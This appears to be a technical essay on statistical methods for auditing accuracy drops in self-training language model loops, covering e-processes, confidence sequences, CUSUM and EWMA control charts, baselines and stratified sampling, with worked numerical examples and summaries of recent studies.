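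The multipliers describe a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes half of his money, at even odds, on each flip being a loss. If accuracy has not changed, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game he can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise he could quit whenever he got there and end with more than 1 on average. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, also holds if the model has improved, because the odds are then against him. With these multipliers, his total jumps past 20 instead of landing exactly on it, which lowers the actual false alarm rate to about 4%, however long the audit runs.

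The typical time to an alarm depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. If 75% of flips are losses, each flip adds

0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.131.

Since ln 20 ≈ 3.0, the alarm takes about 23 flips on average to go off, or 230 inputs at a flip rate of 10%. If 90% of flips are losses (an eight-point drop), it takes about 10 flips, or 100 inputs. Overshoot raises the averages to about 24 and 11 flips, respectively.

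Allowing an audit to stop early makes the threshold slightly stricter. In the earlier audit, with 19 losses and 6 gains, the e-process ends at 34.6, well above the threshold of 20. With 18 losses and 7 gains, the fixed-size test still detects a drop, but the e-process ends at 11.5, below the threshold.

The false alarm guarantee requires that, if there is no drop, each flip is no more likely to be a loss than a gain, regardless of earlier flips. The auditors must also choose each stake before seeing the label. They don't need a normal approximation or a planned number of looks. But an e-process does not guarantee any particular power, and too large a stake can make it useless. If 62.5% of flips are losses, the total tends to shrink over many flips with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, so many audits would never raise an alarm. By staking a quarter of the money (multipliers of 1.25 and 0.75), the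 auditors would detect this smaller drop after about 95 flips.

Auditors who don't know how large a drop to expect can put half of the starting money on each of the two stakes and add the results. The total reaches 20 no later than either stake alone would have reached 40. Ignoring overshoot, reaching 20 takes at most about 28 flips on average when 75% are losses and 117 when 62.5% are. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) extends this idea by averaging over every stake from zero up to a chosen maximum.

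### Confidence sequences

An early alarm tends to exaggerate the drop, as does any alarm from a small sample. The fastest possible alarm comes after eight straight losses. If those losses take 80 inputs to accumulate, the measured drop is ten points.

A confidence sequence gives auditors a range for the drop that stays valid whenever they stop. They run a separate e-process against every possible value of the drop and keep the values whose e-processes have never reached 20. With at least 95% probability, the range contains the true value throughout the audit. An ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed to contain it with that probability only at a sample size chosen beforehand. As with other e-processes, the scores must have known limits, and the auditors must know how they drew the inputs.

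A range that allows unlimited looks at the data is wider than an ordinary interval. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro. An ordinary paired test could not reliably separate four of the nine pairs. Allowing unlimited looks roughly doubled the threshold for separating a pair and left one more pair unresolved.

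### When stopping early saves labels

In the standard case, an exact fixed-size test needs about 270 inputs. With the same limit, the e-process catches the five-point drop only about 69% of the time, and it needs a limit of about 350 inputs to reach 80% power.

| True drop | Fixed-size test | E-process with a limit of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 345 |
| 5 points | 270 | 210 |
| 8 points | 270 | 110 |

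*Approximate average number of inputs at a flip rate of 10%.*

The e-process needs about 60 fewer inputs than a fixed-size test when accuracy has fallen by five points, but about 75 more when nothing has changed. It would save labels overall only if more than half of the audited rounds contained a five-point drop. If the usual drop were eight points, about a third would be enough. A loop that rarely goes wrong would therefore use more labels with this e-process than with a fixed-size test, unless the auditors also have a valid way to stop early when the model is fine.

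### Experiments on language models in 2026

Published label savings depend heavily on the baseline. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a confidence sequence that uses a smaller model's predictions and favours uncertain inputs, and tests it on sentiment classification (SST-2), MMLU and news topics (AG News). Each test stopped when the range for the model's error rate was five percentage points wide.

| Method | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
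|---|---|---|---|
| Standard e-process | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| CELEUS without the smaller model | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

*Median number of labels over six pairs of models, from CELEUS.*

The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard e-process. However, an ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs at most about 1,540 labels if the sample size is fixed in advance. The full method needs more partly because it lets auditors check the results as often as they like, and partly because it makes a cautious correction for the difference between the benchmark and the wider population it represents.

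A separate simulation compared the error rates of these methods with that of Cer-Eval, an earlier method that uses the same labels both to group the inputs and to compute the interval. When Cer-Eval stopped, its intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. CELEUS's intervals missed it 2.1% of the time.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's design to results from 206 vision-language models. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took about 20% of the benchmark's 14,400 examples. The paper also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When two models' scores differed by more than two points, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the examples, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed them all.

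The sequential design separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples, but it could use up to twelve times as many examples. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed-size test is more powerful at the same sample size. They do not report how often their procedure found a difference between equally good models.

*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) also found larger savings when the gap between models was larger. It used an e-process to test whether one model beat another on at least one of ten groups of tasks. The test needed 79.5% fewer items than the full sequence when the average gap was 22.8 points, and 54.7% fewer when it was 9.0 points. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on more efficient evaluation and likewise concluded that close comparisons may need almost the whole benchmark. This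 applies to self-training loops, where declines are typically small.

Predicting which inputs are most informative does not always work better than sampling at random. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated benchmarks of 500 questions and used earlier models' results to predict which questions would be most informative. They counted the questions needed to estimate accuracy within ranges 5 to 15 points wide. No selection rule was best on every benchmark, and random selection was often competitive. A rule that rarely selects certain questions must weight them heavily when it does, which forces the bets to stay small. Random sampling is probably the safer choice for a first sequential audit.

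### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesian statisticians think early looks need no correction. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which is what the auditors believed before the audit, and updates it with the data to give a posterior. The result does not depend on why the auditors stopped. Suppose they initially consider every share of losses equally likely and then observe 15 losses and 5 gains. The posterior probability that the model has got worse is 98.7%, whether they had planned for 20 flips or checked after each one.

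Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, applies this principle in a tool for the UK AI Security Institute. The tool stops an evaluation when the Bayesian interval for a score is narrow enough, or when more data no longer narrows it much. Pilditch tried it in nine settings, most with 200 items answered ten times each. Stopping early would have removed 57% to 97% of the answers and changed the score by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. An audit with one answer per input has fewer answers to cut, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from leaner designs.

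Frequentists reply that the rule will raise too many false alarms in the long run. Suppose the auditors use the same prior, check after every flip, and raise an alarm once the posterior probability of a decline reaches 95%. Four straight losses trigger the alarm, and an unchanged model produces them at the start of one audit in 16. By the 20th flip, the rule has raised a false alarm in 16.5% of audits of an unchanged model. In Pilditch's own simulations, the intervals contained the true value about 80% of the time instead of the nominal 94%. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and stresses that the tool guarantees a narrow interval, not frequentist coverage.

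Frequentists measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of unchanged models that fail the audit, whereas Bayesians measure the share of alarms that are false. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) reports both for simulated tests that stopped when the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that averages over the prior, passed 9. Continuous monitoring raised the false alarm rate from 1.8% to 6%, but 9% of the alarms were false, close to the intended 10%.

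That second figure is reliable only if the prior matches how often real models get worse, which auditors of a new self-training loop seldom know. Ramdas and colleagues accept that planned looks do no harm when the prior expresses genuine beliefs, but warn that priors chosen for convenience cause problems. The prior in the example above does badly because it gives zero probability to a model that has not changed at all.

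*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) shows that, under suitable conditions, raising an alarm only when the Bayes factor reaches 20 keeps the false alarm rate at 5% even with optional stopping. The e-process on flips is a Bayes factor for 75% losses against 50%, so both sides can accept the calculation as a practical compromise, even if they interpret the result differently.

### Stopping because the model looks fine

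Auditors need a separate rule for passing a model early. If they pass it as soon as gains outnumber losses, they will pass a model that has fallen by five points in about a third of its audits, and in a quarter of all its audits they will do so on the first flip. A low e-process value is not enough to justify a pass either, because the value also tends to fall when the model has dropped by less than the stake was designed for.

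To pass a model, the auditors need evidence against a drop of five points or more, as in a non-inferiority test. They can run a second e-process that also counts inputs without a flip. If x is 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 otherwise, each input multiplies the total by

1 + 0.4 × (0.05 − x).

The multiplier is 0.62 for a loss, 1.42 for a gain and 1.02 for an input without a flip. If accuracy has fallen by exactly five points, the average multiplier is 1 at any flip rate, and larger drops make it lower. An audit that passes the model when the running product reaches 20 will therefore pass a model that has fallen by five points or more at most 5% of the time.

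At a flip rate of 10%, an unchanged model passes after about 260 inputs on average, close to the 247 from the formula for a fixed-size test. A model that has lost two points needs about 950. A clearly improved model passes much sooner, so this rule mainly saves labels when a round of training has worked well.

The auditors can run both e-processes together and stop when either reaches 20. Zhou and colleagues use four tests because they distinguish three verdicts: improved, worsened and negligibly changed. They call a change negligible only after one test has ruled out a large decline and another has ruled out a large improvement. They raise each threshold to 40 to keep the total probability of a wrong verdict at 5%. Auditors who welcome any improvement can leave out the test that rules out a large one.

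If the label budget runs out before the audit reaches a decision, the result is inconclusive. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, noted that readers of a medical trial would probably take such a result to mean that the two treatments were about equally effective. An audit report could be misread the same way, so it should state plainly that the model has not passed.

### Random order and a fixed model

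The order of the labels doesn't affect the result of a fixed-size test. A sequential test uses only the inputs that the auditors reach before stopping, so these must be representative. In the earlier medical example, the new version improved overall but lost 40 dosage questions and gained only 5. If the dosage questions came first, the e-process would raise an alarm after about 25 of them, on average. If they came last, the auditors could pass the model after about 90 general questions, before seeing any dosage questions.

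Shuffling the inputs before the audit prevents this. Pilditch notes that Inspect, the evaluation software the tool works with, does not shuffle by default. The results should also enter the test in the shuffled order, even if labellers finish the easy cases first.

Shuffling does not make related inputs independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which uses a betting test on vision-language models, warns that scores from the same episode need separate treatment. If an audit includes several questions about one document, the auditors should combine the scores for those questions into one and place a single bet on it.

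The model, its settings and the labelling instructions must also stay the same until the audit ends. If the loop installs a new version halfway through, an alarm can show that at least one version was worse than the reference model, but not which one. A pass is riskier, because good results from the first version can hide damage in its replacement. Evidence from several rounds can be combined to raise one alarm only if the test is about the whole series of versions rather than the latest one.

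## Accumulating evidence across rounds

Several small audits can together reveal a drop that none of them shows alone. Suppose the reference accuracy is exactly 80%, and auditors label 50 fresh answers in each of ten rounds and find between 36 and 39 correct each time. No single round raises an alarm, because the exact test for 50 labels requires 34 or fewer correct answers. But if the counts add up to 375 out of 500, the combined result is strong evidence of a drop, since an unchanged model would do that badly only about 0.4% of the time.

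Testing each round separately uses these labels inefficiently. If accuracy has been 75% throughout, at least one of the ten tests detects the drop 83% of the time, but if the model has not changed, at least one gives a false alarm 27% of the time. A single test on all 500 labels detects the drop about as often (84%), with a false alarm rate of only 4.4%.

However, the pooled test produces no result until round 10, and good rounds before a drop dilute the evidence from the bad rounds after it. Auditors rarely know when a drop will begin. Factories use control charts to handle the same problem with machines that drift out of adjustment.

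### Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts

A control chart plots a value for each round and raises an alarm when that value crosses a limit. Its average run length is the mean number of rounds before a false alarm. Its detection delay is the number of rounds between the start of a drop and the alarm.

A Shewhart chart, the earliest kind of control chart, judges each round by itself. With 50 labels a round, auditors might raise an alarm at 18 or more errors, which an unchanged model makes in 0.63% of rounds. The average run length, here the average number of rounds until a false alarm, is the reciprocal of that rate, or about 160. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives about 370 observations for the limits factories commonly use, which are three standard errors on either side of the target.

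E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up evidence from successive rounds but never lets the total fall below zero:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + s_t), starting from C_0 = 0.

Here s_t is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for round t, which is the probability of the round's results after the drop divided by their probability before it. The chart raises an alarm when C_t reaches a threshold h. Because C_t cannot fall below zero, a long run of good rounds cannot hide a later drop.

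The third chart uses an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* traces to a 1959 paper by Roberts. If x_t is the accuracy measured in round t, the chart plots

Z_t = λ·x_t + (1 − λ)·Z_(t−1),

starting from the reference accuracy. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ gives the chart a longer memory. The alarm limit is k standard errors below the reference accuracy, where the standard error of Z_t is

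σ·√( [λ/(2 − λ)]·[1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)] )

and σ is the standard error of a single round. With 50 labels, σ is 5.7 points. For λ = 0.2 and k = 2.5, the limit starts at 77.2% in round 1 and settles at 75.3%. After a sudden five-point drop, the average has on average taken in about two-thirds of the fall after five rounds. Auditors can look up combinations of λ and k that give the run length they want in tables such as the one in SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*.

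### A CUSUM for the standard case

For a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, each error adds ln(0.25/0.20) ≈ 0.223 to the sum, and each correct answer adds ln(0.75/0.80) ≈ −0.065. With 50 labels a round, the sum rises after 12 or more errors and falls after 11 or fewer. This turning point is about halfway between the 10 errors expected before the drop and the 12.5 expected after it, in line with the design rule in Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*.

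| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 50 answers | 9 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0.23 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.48 | 2.56 | 2.79 | 3.30 |

*Invented results. The alarm threshold is ln 20 ≈ 3.00.*

The chart raises an alarm in round 8, although no round has the 16 errors that a separate 50-label test would need.

At 75% accuracy, the sum gains 0.37 a round on average and takes about eight rounds, or 400 labels, to reach ln 20, close to the 418 a single audit needs in the standard case. At 80% accuracy, the sum would lose 0.35 a round if it could fall below zero. The average run length with this threshold is about 140 rounds.

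By direct calculation, the chart has about a 5% chance of raising any false alarm in a ten-round loop. If a drop is present from round 1, the chart detects it by the end of round 10 about three-quarters of the time. If the drop begins in round 6, the chart detects it by the end of round 10 less than half the time, because only 250 labels come from the damaged model.

### Comparing the charts fairly

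Auditors can make any chart faster by loosening its limit, but it will then raise more false alarms. Detection delays are therefore comparable only when the charts have the same average run length. Both charts in the table below have an average run length of about 160 rounds, which requires raising the CUSUM threshold slightly, to 3.14.

| Change in accuracy | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop of 5 points | 18 | 8 |
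| Sudden drop of 10 points | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Sudden drop of 15 points | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Sudden drop of 20 points | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Decline of 1 point a round | 9.5 | 8 |

*Approximate average number of rounds to an alarm with 50 labels a round, starting from 80% and a CUSUM of zero.*

The Shewhart chart is slightly faster at detecting a collapse, and the CUSUM is much faster at detecting a small drop that persists. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* also recommends the CUSUM for gradual drift. Its advantage for gradual drift is modest here, because by round 8 the model has lost eight points and the decline has begun to show in single rounds. An EWMA chart with a small λ usually performs about as well as a CUSUM on small drops and slow declines. Auditors who want to catch both collapses and small persistent drops can add a strict Shewhart limit to a CUSUM, if they count the false alarms from both together.

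When the distributions before and after the change are both known, the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for its run length, according to the review of earlier work in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023). In a self-training loop, nobody knows the second distribution in advance. A CUSUM designed for a five-point drop is still a reasonable choice for a ten-point drop, but it may take very long to detect a two-point drop. After a two-point drop to 78% accuracy, the average step in its sum is slightly negative, so the sum reaches the threshold only when the samples happen to contain unusually many errors.

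### E-detectors and short loops

The run length of 140 rounds comes from a calculation for independent labels and a known baseline. Shin and colleagues prove a more general guarantee with what they call e-detectors. An e-detector is a running total M that cannot be negative and satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping rule τ when nothing has changed. If auditors stop when M reaches A, then M_τ is at least A, so the average run length must be at least A as well.

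A group of gamblers shows how to build one. In each round, a new gambler arrives with one unit of money and bets on a drop, as in the e-process described earlier. The game is fair if accuracy has not changed, so after τ rounds the gamblers together hold, on average, no more than the τ units they brought. Adding up their money gives the Shiryaev–Roberts chart, and following only the richest gives the CUSUM. If L_t is the likelihood ratio for round t,

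Shiryaev–Roberts: M_t = L_t·(M_(t−1) + 1)

CUSUM: M_t = L_t·max(M_(t−1), 1).

Taking logarithms of the second formula gives the earlier sum, with the same alarms. Unlike a single e-process that starts in round 1, a gambler who arrives just before the drop has not lost money on the good rounds. After ten good rounds, the logarithm of the single e-process would have fallen to about −3.5 on average, and it would then need about 18 rounds at 75% to reach ln 20.

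For a threshold of A = 20, the theorem guarantees a run length of at least 20 updates. This bound is conservative, especially for the CUSUM, whose run length in the standard case is about seven times longer. If the auditors update the total after every label, the theorem guarantees only 20 labels, which is less than half an audit, so they should multiply the ratios of all 50 labels and update the total once a round.

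A long average run length gives little assurance against false alarms in a loop of three to ten rounds. A Shewhart chart with an average run length of 20 rounds has a 40% chance of a false alarm within the first ten. The chance of a false alarm within a set number of rounds is more useful to know, and Saha and Ramdas (2026) bound it for e-detectors in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. When nothing has changed, an e-detector with threshold A has at most an m/A chance of raising an alarm within m rounds.

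To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, auditors need A = 60 for three rounds and A = 200 for ten. At 50 labels a round, a CUSUM with A = 200 takes about 14 rounds to detect the standard drop, which is longer than the loop. Detecting it in five rounds would take roughly 145 labels a round. Relying on the bound therefore requires more labels than necessary when auditors can calculate the risk directly. With A = 20, the bound guarantees only that the chance of a false alarm in ten rounds is at most 50%, while the direct calculation for the CUSUM gave about 5%. The bound is more useful for graded answers or other scores whose distribution nobody knows.

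Saha and Ramdas also describe a version that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It gives each possible starting time a weight, and the weights sum to at most one. Later starting times get smaller weights, so the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. A loop with a known end does not need this version.

### When every round is a new model

Control charts assume that a process stays the same until something goes wrong. But a self-training loop produces a different model every round, and accuracy may rise and fall without ever being stable.

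The false alarm guarantee holds even if the model versions differ, provided each is at least 80% accurate on the inputs the auditors sample. An error multiplies the CUSUM's likelihood ratio by 1.25 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.9375, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 at 80% accuracy and lower at any higher accuracy. Shin and colleagues' run-length result does not require independent or identically distributed data. The detection delay of eight rounds is less certain, because it assumes that accuracy falls to 75% and stays there.

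The inputs must be fresh in every round, however, because ten audits on the same 50 inputs provide almost no more information about population accuracy than one. Suppose the auditors reuse 50 inputs and an unchanged model gets 12 of them wrong, which is a result at least this bad in 29% of samples. Those 12 errors add 0.23 to the sum in every round, and the chart raises a false alarm in round 14.

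Early gains can hide later losses if a monitor averages over the whole history. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data after release. This is close to self-training and can end in near-zero accuracy. They started from a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that monitors a fixed model with true labels. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the model's average error rate since monitoring began exceeds an upper limit on its original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit is valid at every point in time. Schirmer and colleagues showed that the guarantee still holds when the model changes at every step. They then replaced the labels with the model's own uncertainty, which requires an extra assumption about how well uncertainty separates right answers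 from wrong ones.

Suppose a loop runs at 84% for five rounds and then falls to 75%. Even with no sampling error, its average accuracy since round 1 stays at or above 80% for the first four rounds after the drop. With a tolerance of two points, the average has to fall below 78%, which takes more than ten rounds. A CUSUM avoids this problem because its sum is near zero when the drop begins.

### An uncertain baseline

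All these charts compare new results with a baseline that the auditors have to estimate. If they measure round 0 on 418 labels, the standard error is about two points, so nearly a third of such baselines are off by two points or more.

A chart repeats any error in the baseline estimate in every round. If the true accuracy is 80% but the baseline sample gave 82%, a CUSUM designed for a five-point drop raises a false alarm after fewer than 30 rounds on average, instead of 140. If the sample gave 78%, the chart takes about 17 rounds to detect a fall to 75%, instead of eight. More audits do not correct either error, because they add no labels to the baseline.

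Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows for this uncertainty by setting aside part of the permitted false alarm rate for the baseline. When the baseline sample is small, the method needs many fresh labels to detect a decline. With 418 baseline labels and half of a 5% false alarm rate set aside, the upper limit for an original error rate measured at 20% is about 23.8%. A model whose error rate is now 25% exceeds that limit by only 1.2 points. Confirming this would take more than 5,000 fresh labels, before any allowance for repeated checks.

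Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about small baselines in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. Their monitor learns from past text or images what might be changing, bets on it, and compares each new item with a calibration set from before the change. Its guarantee on the average run length before a false alarm is exact only as the calibration set grows without limit, but sets of 30 items were enough in their experiments. This doesn't mean that 30 labels are enough to measure a model's accuracy, because the standard error would be seven points. And because the guarantee covers only the average, some calibration sets can cause frequent false alarms if others make them very rare.

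The same team tried the method on clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a known model update. The monitors that learned what to look for detected the update much sooner than those with a fixed measure. But many of the rheumatologists who used the system reported that the update had improved the notes. People must therefore judge whether a detected change in outputs is a decline, whereas an accuracy chart built on human labels shows whether accuracy rose or fell.

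### Fixed and moving baselines

The most reliable remedy for an uncertain baseline is to keep the reference model and run it on each round's fresh inputs, so that every audit compares the two models on the same inputs. A CUSUM can then track flips, which are inputs that only one of the models gets right. It adds ln 1.5 for each loss, where only the reference model is right, and subtracts ln 2 for each gain, where only the new model is right. With 50 inputs a round and a flip rate of 10%, it detects a five-point drop in about five rounds. If people judge both answers, that takes about 500 judgements, compared with about 400 for the ordinary CUSUM, so pairing saves labels only if software can find the disagreements. The paired chart also becomes slower as the model diverges from the reference. At a flip rate of 20%, the same drop takes nine or ten rounds to detect, even when the amounts added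 and subtracted are adjusted for the smaller imbalance between losses and gains.

A moving baseline compares each version with the previous one and keeps the flip rate low, but it accumulates evidence badly. If every round has its own separate sample, adding up the changes from one round to the next cancels all the audits in between:

(x_1 − x_0) + (x_2 − x_1) + … + (x_10 − x_9) = x_10 − x_0.

After ten rounds, the auditors have only the information in the first and last samples.

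Rerunning the previous version on new inputs avoids this cancellation, but the sampling errors still add up. Suppose accuracy falls by one point a round for ten rounds. With 50 inputs per comparison and a 10% flip rate, each comparison has a standard error of 4.5 points, and the sum of all ten has a standard error of 14 points, which is larger than the ten-point drop. Comparing round 10 directly with round 0, with just 50 inputs and a 20% flip rate, gives a standard error of 6.3 points.

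A fixed baseline can miss the loss of gains made after it was set. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) cites a related concern from work on groups of AI agents, that fixed baselines may be inadequate when the agents learn. Auditors can run a second chart against the best accepted version and change its baseline only when they formally accept a better one. Two charts have up to twice the chance of a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold. The second chart's baseline must also come from fresh labels, because of the selection bias described earlier.

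### Restarting after an alarm

A chart's test ends when it raises an alarm, and the auditors have to decide what happened before they start another. Xie lists several responses for deployed language models, including asking for human review, falling back to another system and suspending a feature, and adds that old guarantees may have to be re-established after a change.

If the team returns to the last accepted version, the auditors can set the sum to zero and keep the old baseline. If the team accepts the lower accuracy, the auditors need a new baseline from fresh labels, not the ones that triggered the alarm, because those tend to exaggerate the drop. A baseline taken from them would be too low and could hide the next decline.

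Each restart also adds another chance of a false alarm. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this problem while detecting new trends in Reddit posts about ChatGPT. When a test finds that the system's summary of the posts' topics no longer fits, the system computes a new summary and baseline, and the next test gets a smaller share of a fixed error budget. An audit could allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. With e-processes, the threshold would start at 40 and double with each restart, which would make the next drop slower to detect.

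Dai and colleagues also let users reset the tests whenever the company releases a new model. This is sensible when releases are months apart. But every round of a self-training loop produces a new model, so the same rule would reset the tests each round and no evidence would accumulate across rounds.

### Thresholds from another model

Auditors who have little history for a model may want to borrow a threshold from a different one. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested this on 100-turn dialogues in which a language model had to track quantities such as budgets or stocks. Every turn had an exact correct answer. For each model, the questions became harder at scheduled turns in 18 dialogues, and another 12 dialogues had no scheduled change.

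Şenol developed the alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM chart on accuracy over the last 20 turns detected 6 of 18 changes in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B within 33 turns. The threshold carried over from GPT-4o-mini caused only part of this poor detection. The chart also could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change in some dialogues came at turn 34.

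A redesigned CUSUM, which used individual answers and a baseline of turns 1 to 30, detected 14 and 15 of the 18 changes. It raised no false alarms for GPT-4o-mini but raised them in 3 of Llama's 12 dialogues without a scheduled change, so its false alarm rate also differed between the models. Şenol designed this second chart after seeing the first one fail, so its detection rate is less convincing than one from a planned test.

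Pooling dialogues helped more. In simulations that started from 80% accuracy, a chart on one dialogue reached 80% power only for drops of about 50 points. Pooling six dialogues at each turn reduced this to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. On the real data, charts that pooled six dialogues detected all three patterns of change in both models. Each model had only two pooled series without a scheduled change, and one of Gemma's raised a false alarm, so the true false alarm rate could be almost anything.

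In another part of the study, the models saw the whole conversation, including their own earlier answers, and accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within about 20 turns. The decline began at turn 1, before the charts had a baseline, and also occurred in the dialogues meant to show normal behaviour. In most configurations, no threshold on accuracy met the 5% false alarm target. The same problem arises in self-training if auditors take the baseline from the first few rounds, so they should take it at round 0, before self-training begins.

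## Directing audits at rare or hard inputs

A model can get worse on a small group of inputs for many rounds without a visible drop in overall accuracy. In the earlier medical example, accuracy on drug dosages halved while the average rose. Auditors who suspect where a model might fail can label more inputs there, but they then have to correct the average for the uneven sampling.

### Stratified sampling

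A stratum is a group of inputs that the auditors define before labelling, such as dosage questions or questions in one language. In stratified sampling, they draw a separate random sample from each stratum and weight each result by the stratum's share of all inputs. If stratum h has share W_h, accuracy p_h and n_h labels, the estimate and its variance are

Â = Σ W_h·p̂_h and Var(Â) = Σ W_h²·p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h.

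Proportional allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its share. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, also accounts for how much results vary within a stratum. It sets n_h in proportion to W_h·S_h, where S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives both Neyman and proportional allocation by minimising a sum of the form Σ a_h/n_h for a fixed total number of labels. At the minimum, a_h/n_h² is the same in every stratum, so n_h is proportional to √a_h. For the variance, a_h = W_h²·S_h², which gives Neyman allocation. For a Hoeffding bound, which holds whatever the accuracies are, a_h = W_h², which gives proportional allocation.

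Suppose a model is 95% accurate on easy inputs, which make up 90% of the total, and 60% accurate on hard inputs, which make up the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. The table compares four ways to allocate 400 labels.

| Sampling | Easy | Hard | Standard error, overall | Standard error, hard inputs | Variance, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 360 | about 40 | 1.39 | 7.7 | – |
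| Proportional | 360 | 40 | 1.29 | 7.7 | −14% |
| Neyman | 320 | 80 | 1.23 | 5.5 | −23% |
| Equal split | 200 | 200 | 1.43 | 3.5 | +5% |

*Standard errors in percentage points. The last column is relative to simple random sampling.*

The gain for the overall average is modest, even though the two strata differ by 35 points. Proportional allocation removes only the error from drawing too many or too few hard inputs by chance. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) notes that this method gains nothing when all strata have the same accuracy, and concludes that we should not expect large reductions. The method also does little harm, because its variance in a large population is no higher than that of simple random sampling, according to a textbook theorem reproduced in *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025).

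The equal split is more useful for an audit because it measures the hard inputs more than twice as precisely as a random sample does, and its overall estimate is only slightly worse.

Neyman allocation also requires auditors to know each stratum's variability before they have measured it. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) calls it impractical for this reason and uses it only as an ideal to compare other methods with. Auditors can estimate the variability from a pilot sample, but the estimate can be misleading. In the example, a pilot of 20 labels from the easy stratum has a 36% chance of finding no errors. The estimated variability is then zero, and the formula assigns that stratum no further labels.

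*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found a similar failure on real data. Neyman allocation gave a large gain on the image dataset Stanford Cars, but on Pascal VOC 2007 it assigned too few labels to images with a predicted accuracy near 100%, where the results varied considerably. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes a more cautious procedure. It keeps a range of plausible variances for each stratum, draws one at random from each range, and assigns the next label to the stratum where the drawn values predict the largest reduction in error. A stratum can therefore still receive labels after a few perfect results.

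In a self-training loop, allocating labels based on the last round's results can misdirect the audit, even if those results are accurate. The strata where the model did best get the fewest labels relative to their size, but the next round of training may make the model worse on one of them.

### Ten labels in the right place

If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on a stratum containing 2% of inputs, overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points. Detecting that drop from a known baseline of 80% takes about 15,600 random labels. A paired comparison with a flip rate of 10% takes about 9,700 inputs.

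Ten labels inside the stratum are enough if the auditors know the model's earlier accuracy there. They raise an alarm at six or fewer correct answers, which happens 1.3% of the time at 90% accuracy and 83% of the time at 50%.

This works because the local drop is large and the baseline is known. The same ten labels catch a fall from 90% to 80% only 12% of the time, and detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 70 labels. If the auditors run the reference model on the same ten inputs instead of relying on a known baseline, the paired test needs at least five flips. When the drop consists of losses on 40% of the inputs and no gains, ten inputs contain at least five losses only 37% of the time. Using sixteen inputs, which takes 32 judgements, raises the power to 83%.

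### Many strata, many chances of a false alarm

Auditors rarely know which stratum will get worse, so they test several. With 20 strata, ten labels in each and an alarm at six or fewer correct, an unchanged model has a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each stratum. Meeting that limit means lowering the alarm threshold to five or fewer correct, which reduces power to 62%. With 15 labels per stratum and an alarm at nine or fewer correct, power rises to 85%. This takes 300 labels in total, fewer than the 418 needed to detect a five-point drop in the average.

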